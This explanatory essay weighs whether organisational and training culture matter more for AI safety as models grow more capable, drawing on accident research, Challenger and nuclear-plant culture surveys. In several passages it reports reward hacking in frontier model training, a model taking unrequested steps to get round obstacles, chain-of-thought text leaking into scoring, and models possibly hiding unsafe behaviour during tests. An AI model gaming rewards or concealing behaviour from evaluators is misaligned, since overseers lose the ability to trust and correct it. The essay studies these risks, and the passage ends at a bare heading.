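# Organisations and training culture in AI safety: do they matter more as AI systems grow more capable?

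## The claim and its terms

Organisations train, test and use every advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system, and some researchers argue that a system's safety depends on how well those organisations work. In an early version of this argument, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) wrote that mistakes in design and failures by people do more damage as technology grows more powerful. With a machine gun, a man in a rage can kill hundreds of people within minutes, far more than he could hurt with his fists. Dietterich expected AI to produce many more cases of this "fault magnification", in self-driving cars, surgical robots, policing, infrastructure and weapons, and concluded that only organisations able to maintain high reliability should deploy it. The standard comes from studies of *high-reliability organisations*,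 which run hazardous technology, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, with very few serious accidents.

In the comparison, the man's temper gets no worse when he picks up the gun, but he does more damage. This gives a reason to think that a given human fault does more harm through a stronger tool, but not that faults become more common. It also leaves open whether to work on the man's temper or to keep the gun away from him. Dietterich combines the two by concluding that an organisation should go without the technology if it cannot become reliable.

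The comparison with a gun fits less well now, because a gun does nothing until somebody fires it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave to a limited set of customers in April 2026. The model can reportedly do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, and it sometimes takes worrying steps of its own to get round an obstacle. Dietterich wrote mostly about the users of AI, such as police forces and navies. With systems like this one, much of the argument is now about the *frontier AI companies*, which train the most capable general models of their time.

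### Two claims

Dietterich's note makes two claims that are easily confused. The *dependence claim* is that an AI system's safety depends on the organisations that develop and use it. The *scaling claim* is that this dependence matters more as capability rises. *Capability* here means the range and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can carry out, including without supervision.

The substantive version of the claim that AI safety depends on organisations is that two companies with the same technical knowledge and similar models could end up with very different levels of risk, because one notices trouble and acts on it and the other does not. The weaker version, that somebody has to build AI systems, is trivial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in its system, the resulting risk depends in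 large part on its processes for identifying and responding to such behaviour. Safety engineers have long worked from a similar idea, that safety arises from how people, organisations and equipment interact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, applies that idea to AI.

One can accept all this and have no view on scaling. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to drift towards failure "regardless of how capable AI systems become". Commercial pressure makes safety work look like friction, and each release that passes without disaster seems to justify the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's name for the result is the *normalisation of deviance*: people gradually accept warning signs because nothing bad has yet followed. None of this needs the models to be strong.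 It would apply to a company making mediocre ones. (Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence, which includes staff departures and revised safety policies, would also fit companies that are simply learning.)

One can also accept dependence and reject scaling outright. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that other models had, for the first time, played a significant role in supervising a model's training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Someone who expects that practice to spread could grant that today's systems depend on careful staff and still predict that the dependence will shrink as better models take over the checking. The announcement does not show that this will happen, since somebody still has to choose the supervising models and decide what to do about their findings. But the position is coherent,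 and evidence that organisations matter now would not refute it.

Some in the AI industry support the claim that organisations and training culture matter more as AI systems grow more capable. Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk in a model of that capability, but that they reflected a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models". In its critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, which studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, says more bluntly that the period in which such failures are "mostly embarrassing rather than catastrophic" is ending.

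### What "matters more" can mean

People who say that organisation matters more as AI improves may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim that organisations and training culture matter more as AI systems grow more capable can mean three things. The first is that an accident caused by an organisational mistake does more harm. The second is that organisational causes make up a larger share of the total risk, compared with, say, gaps in scientific understanding. The third is that improving an organisation removes more risk than it used to. This third version is the hardest to establish, but anyone deciding where to spend money or effort needs to know how much risk an improvement would remove.

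Organisations can matter more by one measure and less by another, as an invented example shows. An older system has a 5% chance of a serious accident that would do 1 unit of harm. Four percentage points of that chance come from lapses a well-run company would have avoided, and one comes from technical problems that nobody can yet solve. A more capable successor has a 30% chance of an accident that would do 100 units of harm, with 10 points from avoidable lapses and 20 from unsolved problems. The organisational share of the risk has fallen from four-fifths to one-third, but the expected harm that a perfectly run company could remove has risen from 0.04 units (4% of 1) to 10 units (10% of 100).

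Now suppose instead that the successor were certain to fail however carefully anyone built it. The stakes would be as high as before or higher, but a careful company and a careless one would have the same accident, so the size of the harm alone does not show how much careful work matters. Better organisation would help only if it led the company not to build the system at all, which is a different remedy from building it well.

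Disagreements about real companies sometimes depend on how much better management would help with safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi argues that if the main need is operational excellence and concern for safety, Anthropic has some faults to fix but the goal looks achievable, whereas if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim for everyone. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how Anthropic is run and still disagree about how much running it better would help.

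The organisation's share of the risk is hard to define because the causes of an accident do not divide up neatly. Barkett and colleagues discuss the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had chosen to redesign an existing aircraft because this was faster and cheaper than building a new one, and in the redesign it made the software rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. The aircraft would probably have kept flying if the sensor had worked or if Boeing had insisted on two. Each accident could be blamed entirely on either cause, so any percentage assigned to "the organisation" is partly arbitrary. Claims about removable risk avoid this problem because they concern only how much the risk would fall if the company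 worked differently.

### How a frontier model is made

Training a frontier model begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July 2026, lists the pretraining data as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. At this stage, research leaders decide how large a model to train, and data teams decide which data to include and which to filter out.

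Post-training comes next and turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Paid crowd workers compare answers and try to provoke bad ones. Much of the work is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher score. Engineers write the *training environments*, each consisting of a task, its tools and its scoring rule. If a scoring rule has a loophole, the model may learn *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Other staff look for such loopholes and watch the training as it runs, and somebody has to decide when to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report. In April Anthropic froze changes to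 its environments for about a month and found faults, including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, in more than 10% of those in use.

Evaluators test snapshots of the model while it is still being trained. They also test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, to see what the model could do without them. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself and brought in outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, for some. The evaluators choose what to look for, and managers decide which results are serious enough to justify a delay.

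Companies then use a new model internally, often before any customer sees it. This stage gets less public attention than release, though the model may already be writing code and helping to train its successors. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview in research, model training and security work, and the company later admitted that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first decided to deploy the model internally. It also introduced a 24-hour review focused on alignment before wider internal use as an agent. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes this step as important and overlooked.

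Senior people decide whether to release a model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the current version of Anthropic's safety policy as giving the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust each a veto over big advances in capability, but stresses that the company can change the policy at any time. Other staff write the public documents that describe the risks. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches at OpenAI before resigning in 2026 and writing that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Decisions continue after launch. For example, OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misbehaviour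 whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power.

### Alignment and the two cultures

*Alignment* is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A better-aligned model can still pose more risk. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model could do more and people supervised it less.

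Part of the evidence about alignment comes from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Researchers read it for signs of planned misbehaviour, so developers try not to base rewards on it. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to write that way while behaving as before.

*Safety culture* means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation responds to danger when nobody is forcing it to act. Safety researchers grade these cultures on a scale from "pathological", where people deny problems and look for someone to blame, to "generative", where they look for hidden faults before an accident exposes them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, cautions that nobody can install a culture as if it were an operating system. Culture affects whether a junior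 engineer who is worried about a launch will think of trying to stop it, and whether colleagues will treat the objection as legitimate, but it does not itself stop the launch.

*Training culture*, a working label here rather than a settled term, is a narrower idea. It covers the habits, incentives and standards of the people who train a model, including what they let the training reward. A company might have a good safety culture in most respects, with staff who speak up and managers who listen, and still be careless about its training environments. An error at Anthropic suggests how. In about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview, the scoring code had access to the model's chain of thought because of a technical error that had also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research guessed, and labelled it wild speculation, that many groups had been building environments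 in parallel while nobody was directly responsible for checking that all of them avoided the mistake. It estimated that a process to catch such faults fairly reliably would have taken a couple of person-weeks. If that is roughly right, Anthropic could have removed the risk with little work. However, Redwood Research did not treat the episode as typical of Anthropic's safety work, since keeping the chain of thought out of the scoring had not been among the company's top priorities.

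## Whether organisations can run dangerous technology without accidents

Sociologists and engineers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent serious accidents with dangerous technology. If some technologies will produce accidents however well people run them, better organisation can remove only part of the risk. Removing the rest would mean building them differently or not building them.

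### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic view after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where more than half of a reactor core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory from his 1984 book, he traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen what the others had missed.

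Perrow thought two properties made such an accident possible. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. An assembly line is *linear*, because a failure halfway along has obvious effects on the next station. *Tight coupling* means that the system has little slack, because its steps must follow a fixed order without delay and few substitutes are available. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so engineers may understand a failure but be unable to stop it. Universities are complex, but their coupling is loose because teachers can be replaced and bad decisions reversed.

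People can usually cope with a system that is either complex or tightly coupled. If it is complex but loosely coupled, they have time to work out what has gone wrong. If it is tightly coupled but linear, they can foresee how a failure will spread and prepare for it. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, several small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. No design or operator is perfect, so this will happen sooner or later. Perrow called the result a *normal accident* because it comes from the way the system is built, even though it may be very rare.

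Adding safeguards does not necessarily help, because each new alarm or backup is another part that can fail and affect the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also encourage people to take more risks.

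Perrow also argued that tight coupling and complexity require conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because the response has to be immediate and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires control by the operators, because only they are close enough to make sense of strange small failures. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could do the most damage.

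The theory covers fewer disasters than its name suggests. Perrow did not count Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak, the Exxon Valdez oil spill or the Challenger space shuttle disaster as normal accidents, because each involved large, avoidable mistakes. He thought preventable accidents were far more common than normal ones and blamed them partly on pressure to produce more. So even Perrow, the main pessimist in this debate, thought organisations had a great deal of responsibility for safety.

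### The case for high reliability

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that could easily have had disasters but had not. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, soon joined them. They looked at air traffic control, a Californian power company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier's crew catches a landing aircraft with a cable. Before each landing, separate teams set four engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen in, and crew members repeat the settings in two other places. This kind of redundancy seems to work. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had caught 250,000 aircraft, which took about a million settings, with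 no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error.

Carrier crews also have an answer to Perrow's problem about who should be in charge. The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has "not only the authority but the obligation" to stop flights when something looks wrong. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for an honest mistake.

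Researchers identified five traits of high-reliability organisations from cases like these. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) explains them using the example of an organisation that failed. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico lit a planned fire to clear 300 acres of dangerous undergrowth. The fire escaped control, destroyed 235 homes and caused about $1 billion in damage.

The first trait is *preoccupation with failure*. Reliable organisations encourage staff to report mistakes, and they study near misses as signs of a wider problem. According to Dietterich, they even take a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. In New Mexico, the burn went ahead even though four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks.

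*Reluctance to simplify* means keeping several explanations of an event open, for example by hiring people with unusual backgrounds and holding frequent adversarial reviews. The man in charge of the burn had rated its difficulty on the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake. Nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. The wrong scale made the burn look easier than it was, and he was not qualified to lead a burn that difficult.

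An organisation with *sensitivity to operations* pays close attention to front-line work. Some have a small group that constantly checks whether the system behaves as its inputs would predict. During the fire, the dispatch office refused to send a fresh crew until someone declared that the fire had escaped, even though the crew was needed to stop it escaping.

*Commitment to resilience* means expecting errors and practising recovery from them. Carrier officers learn several jobs besides their own so they can take over in an emergency. The firefighters had no such backup, and some had been working for almost thirty hours when help arrived.

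The last trait, *deference to expertise*, means that the person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. When the man running the burn asked for help at 3 a.m., the dispatcher said the request would have to wait for a supervisor who started work at 7.

Investigators can easily find broken rules after a disaster. Perrow points out that when they find two suspicious conditions at the scene of an accident, nobody checks the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, concedes that most studies of success still begin by choosing organisations that the researchers already think are reliable, or should be. Without comparable organisations that lack the five traits, it is hard to tell whether the traits cause the good record.

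Even a good record may not last. APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, describes how the US submarine Greeneville went from high to low reliability within hours, as crew members failed to question their commanding officer's actions.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of the US nuclear arsenal. In formerly secret archives, he found a hidden history of close calls, including events during the Cuban missile crisis and the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, in Greenland. The arsenal had seemed likely to support the optimists, since no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and the armed forces had strong reasons to be careful.

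Sagan judged that normal accident theory explained this history better. The conference abstract *Limits of safety* gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often contained hidden *common-mode failures*, in which one cause disables several protections at once. Tight coupling let one failure quickly set off others. The people involved also had their own interests to protect, which limited what the organisation learned from accidents. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the armed forces had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected.

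Sagan later argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, because one error may affect all the guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers may take more risks when they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows only that managers must think carefully about the number of guards, not that more guards would fail to bring a substantial benefit.

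The near misses do not settle the wider dispute either. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that readers can take Sagan's cases as evidence that the country was lucky or that its defences worked. To decide between these readings, we would need to know how many protections were left each time and whether a single cause could have defeated them all.

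### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, and her co-authors think both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. Dulac and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a false signal. The software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Reward hacking is similar, since the scoring code runs exactly as written but rewards behaviour its designers did not intend.

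People can also be unreliable but safe, as when an operator prevents an accident by breaking a bad rule. The operators at Three Mile Island followed a bad rule and failed to prevent an accident.

Leveson and colleagues also found that Perrow's classification does not fit the accident record well. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated mining much lower, although it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity and coupling partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

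They make a similar complaint about the optimists. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Its safety therefore does not show that an organisation can run a tightly coupled system safely. Aircraft carriers in peacetime also have slack, since they can delay or divert planes, and Dulac and colleagues say that carrier landings still have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities.

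On this view, complexity and coupling are mostly design choices, and engineers can often remove a hazard instead of adding another safeguard against it. Accidents are then avoidable, but good habits alone will not prevent them. Preventing them depends largely on whether an organisation will accept a slower or more expensive design.

### A frontier AI company on Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow classed research and development firms, like universities, as complex organisations. A frontier AI company belongs with them because its models produce training data for later models, many teams share code, and nobody fully understands what a model has learned. The faulty scoring code at Anthropic affected three models. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that treating a large model as a single part hides the many components, inputs and human decisions that went into it.

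Training an AI model is loosely coupled, so if somebody notices an error, the company usually has time to correct it. Anthropic could discard days of work on Mythos Preview and later pause changes to its training environments, while a reactor crew has no equivalent options.

Use is more tightly coupled, especially when a model works as an agent. The agent may take many steps before a person looks at any of them, and the company cannot always undo them. Thousands of copies of the same model may be running, and they share the same faults, so one copy is a poor backup for another. The company can still withdraw the model, which gives it more slack than the operator of a nuclear plant has.

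A frontier company therefore looks complex but loosely coupled while it trains a model, and more tightly coupled once the model is in use. More capable models can work alone for longer, so the coupling is likely to tighten if companies let them. This gives some support to the idea that the danger grows with capability. But if Perrow is right, careful staff cannot prevent all the resulting accidents, and the most important organisational decision would be how much to let the model do without a person checking.

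### Mature technology and new models

A serious objection to applying the lessons of aircraft carriers and air traffic control to AI is that these reliable organisations knew their technology very well. Dulac and colleagues quote La Porte and a co-author as saying that such organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Air traffic control had stayed much the same for 30 years, and carriers had undergone only a few major changes in about 75 years.

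AI companies replace their main product every few months. Anthropic released Opus 5 about three months after Mythos Preview reached its first customers. In this respect they are closer to the space shuttle programme, which Dulac and colleagues use as their contrast. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

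Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that the evidence available for AI differs from that for aircraft. Aircraft designers can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI researchers have no comparable accident statistics and no well-defined list of ways a model can fail, and the systems keep changing. Unlike an arresting cable, a model may also hide unsafe behaviour during a test.

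One reply is that carrier operations are less stable than they look. Rochlin and colleagues report that almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. After 1946 the Navy also had to adopt jets, angled decks and radar-controlled landings, with no manuals for fitting the new equipment into existing routines. But replacing the crew is different from replacing the technology, and the Navy usually adopted a new method only after a unit had shown in practice that it was better. Each ship also trained for a long time before deployment. When the Navy cut one carrier's training by two weeks to save money, the risks to the crew and equipment visibly rose. The carriers show that new people can learn to run a dangerous system, but they give little reason to think a company could manage it in a hurry.

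A better reply is that several of the five traits are meant for failures nobody has seen before. Studying near misses and letting junior staff stop the work do not require a complete theory of the technology, and may be most useful when there isn't one. *Unsafe at any AUC* likewise rejects the idea that AI is too new for safety science. It describes hazards such as constant rush, weak internal controls and cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news, which can exist whatever the company is building.

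An AI company can also choose to be more stable by holding a new model back for longer or changing fewer things at once, as Anthropic did for a month. Competition makes this harder, but it is technically possible.

The habits therefore seem to transfer better than the safety record does. The carriers' record does not show that an AI company with all five traits would have equally few accidents. Roberts notes that every organisation in the original studies had taken many years to reach the performance the researchers saw.

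### Dietterich's lessons for AI

Dietterich drew three lessons from this research. The first is that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organisation. The system should watch its own behaviour, its human team and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should also combine several different models, so that an error in one does not decide the outcome. In his slides *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich gave the autonomous systems of the time an A for keeping track of a situation, a B for detecting anomalies, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. The slides are several years old, and today's agents would get different grades.

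The second lesson is the rule that only highly reliable organisations should deploy AI, which Dietterich illustrates with face recognition. South Wales Police used it at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants. The system also raised 2,451 false alarms. It therefore raised 2,685 alarms in all, and the share that were false was

2,451 ÷ (2,451 + 234) = 91.3%.

The 91.3% that Dietterich calls the false alarm rate is the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of innocent people scanned who were flagged. If the cameras had scanned 500,000 innocent people, a number invented here for illustration, the system would have flagged about 0.5% of them. Because wanted people are rare in a crowd, a system can be right about nearly everyone and still be wrong in most of its alarms. The police could reduce the false alarms by requiring a closer match, but they would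 then miss more of the people they were looking for.

The consequences of an alarm depend on who receives it. The 15 events produced an average of 179 alarms each, of which about 16 were correct. A team in a control room could compare the photographs before anyone approached the person. Suppose, again for illustration, that its checks rejected 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct ones. About 123 false alarms and 222 correct ones would remain across the 15 events, raising the share of correct alarms from 9% to 64%. The team could also look for patterns in the errors and keep the list of warrants up to date.

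Dietterich contrasts this with a proposal to put face recognition in the body cameras of US police. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm that is probably wrong. The software could be identical in both cases, but the first organisation has much more time between the alarm and the action. Dietterich did not know what procedures South Wales Police followed, so its example shows only that an organisation could handle the errors.

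The third lesson is that AI should monitor the human team. Dietterich suggested that it might detect overconfidence, complacency or falling attention, and that it should then have the power to halt operations. This would give a machine the same kind of authority as the sailor who can stop flights. Sagan's common-mode failures are an obvious difficulty, because if the same model does the work and watches the team, one fault could disable both the work and the monitoring.

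## Safety culture and whether it predicts accidents

The habits that researchers admired on aircraft carriers are signs of a strong safety culture. Investigators often blame disasters on a weak safety culture, and some regulators and companies try to measure safety culture before an accident happens. If these measurements predicted accidents, outsiders could use them to tell which AI companies were dangerous. There are too few AI companies to test whether they do, so the evidence comes from nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aviation.

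### How the term began

The phrase "safety culture" dates from 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. They first defined it precisely in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

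The advisers thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. Staff also had to stay alert, understand their work and use their judgement. Managers had to make this possible by setting clear responsibilities and hiring enough experienced people to do the work without rushing unduly. Large organisations also needed an independent safety unit that reported to senior management. The advisers expected everyone to reply that they already did all this, so they added a list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

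The definition does not help anyone decide how significant an issue is. The anthropologist Constance Perin, quoted by the sociologist Silbey in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), called this the crux of the matter. People can give a problem all the attention they think it deserves and still misjudge how much it needs.

Chernobyl also turned out to be a more complicated example than it first seemed. After Soviet studies produced new information, the IAEA's advisers put less emphasis on the operators' actions and more on the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. They also described failings in how the Soviet nuclear industry managed and regulated safety.

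### Culture, climate, policy and compliance

Culture is hard to observe. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, start from the work of the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. He defined a culture as the basic assumptions a group has learned while solving its problems and teaches newcomers as the correct way to think. The IAEA's later leaflet *Culture for safety* advises organisations to infer these assumptions from people's behaviour and the norms they express.

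*Safety climate* is easier to measure than safety culture. It is the impression staff share, when asked, of how much their organisation values safety. *Perspectives on safety culture* (Glendon and Stanton) distinguishes between the two terms, but many researchers use them interchangeably. Most statistics about safety culture, including those below, actually describe answers to questionnaires.

People's answers to safety culture questionnaires may differ from what they say in conversation. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration in which questionnaires and interviews gave different results. Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough.

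A written safety policy also differs from a safety culture. The IAEA's advisers wanted every nuclear operator to have a policy, but only as one part of the framework that managers provide. A company can publish an excellent policy that has little effect on what its engineers do when they are busy.

Complying with rules does not guarantee safety if the rules are bad or do not cover the situation. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the Chernobyl operators insisted to investigators that they had followed established procedures. An AI company can comply with its testing policy by running every required test, but its culture would show in how staff responded to a strange result that the policy did not mention.

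### From pathological to generative

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how information flows through them, on a scale from "pathological" through "bureaucratic" to "generative". The psychologist Patrick Hudson later expanded this into a five-step scale: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. A reactive organisation acts after an accident, a calculative one relies on formal systems, and a proactive one looks for problems in advance.

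*‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) shows how the ladder's steps differ in their treatment of rules. In a pathological organisation, people break rules to get the job done. A calculative organisation forbids this, even when people doubt that a rule makes sense. In a generative organisation, managers trust staff to recognise when safety requires them to depart from a rule. An outsider who counted broken rules might therefore find similar numbers at the bottom and top of the ladder.

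The ladder also suggests that organisations improve steadily, one step at a time, which other researchers have questioned. Researchers have not agreed on a score at which a culture becomes healthy. Morrow and colleagues mention that organisations with very different cultures could be equally safe.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint had stiffened in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated this problem at televised hearings, as *Unsafe at any AUC* describes. People at NASA and its contractors had known about trouble with the seals for years, so the decision to keep flying was harder to explain than the technical failure.

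Diane Vaughan tried to answer this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book that introduced the term "normalisation of deviance". The designers of the shuttle's booster joints had not expected the O-rings to suffer any damage. When engineers found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they investigated and judged the risk acceptable. They had calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind the first.

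More flights came back with damaged rings. Engineers compared the new damage with what earlier flights had survived and with what their tests suggested a ring could withstand. When it was worse than before, they analysed it again and usually found a reason to accept it. At first the damage was a departure from the design, but engineers gradually came to expect it, and each safe return seemed to confirm that they had understood it.

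On the evening before the last launch, the forecast was for freezing weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting because the shuttle had never flown in such cold. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence. It was incomplete, and rings had also been damaged in warm weather. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

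In Vaughan's account, NASA and its contractor followed their procedures. They held formal reviews before each flight and had a process for accepting known risks, and engineers recorded the damage and reported it to their superiors. Stricter enforcement would have produced much the same reviews and reports. The problem was that the procedures started from the engineers' earlier judgements, which had slowly shifted.

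A questionnaire could easily miss a gradual loosening of standards. If someone had asked NASA's staff in 1985 whether they reported problems and followed safety procedures, many could honestly have said yes. A more useful question would have been which faults they accepted that would have stopped a flight in 1981.

However, Vaughan was explaining the disaster after it happened. At the time, the same process may look like ordinary learning, because engineers often discover that a fault is less dangerous than they feared. To tell learning from drift, they need a reason for accepting the fault that doesn't depend mainly on the lack of accidents so far.

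### Culture scores at American nuclear plants

An early review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found a widespread belief that safety culture mattered, but less evidence for it in nuclear power than in the chemical industry. Morrow and Barnes of the NRC and Koves of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, later carried out one of the most thorough tests of the idea.

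In the summer of 2010, the researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant to fill in an online questionnaire. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% replied, and 2,876 gave usable answers. These respondents worked at 63 sites, or 97% of those operating in the country. They rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared the averages with the plant's performance records for 2010 and 2011.

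They measured each relationship with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative number means plants with better culture scores had fewer problems, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. The table gives the results for six of the 11 measures. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than one time in 20.

| Measure of trouble | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
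|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Impurities and corrosion in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall culture score correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures in the first year and seven in the second, but only three were significant in both years. If culture scores were unrelated to performance, about one of these 22 comparisons would likely be significant by chance, so 13 is far more than chance would usually produce. The relationship is probably real, but it depends a good deal on the measure and the year.

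Some of the measures also overlap with safety culture itself. NRC inspectors label certain faults as signs of wider problems, such as poor handling of known defects, and the NRC regards these labels as related to safety culture. An inspector who already thinks a plant has a bad culture may apply the labels more readily. This matters less for reactor shutdowns and corrosion, which do not depend on an inspector's opinion.

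Some parts of the questionnaire were more useful than others. Plants where staff saw less of a "questioning attitude" had more complaints to the NRC in both years, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were almost useless because the average answer was 6.54 out of 7, which left little room to distinguish good plants from bad ones. An AI company that asked its researchers whether they cared about safety would probably have the same problem.

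Morrow and colleagues also analysed all nine parts of the questionnaire together. These accounted for 52% of the variation between plants in complaints in 2010 and 24% of the variation in unplanned shutdowns. With nine parts and only 63 plants, some of this fit will be due to chance, and standard corrections reduce the figures to 43% and 12%.

### What the correlations mean in practice

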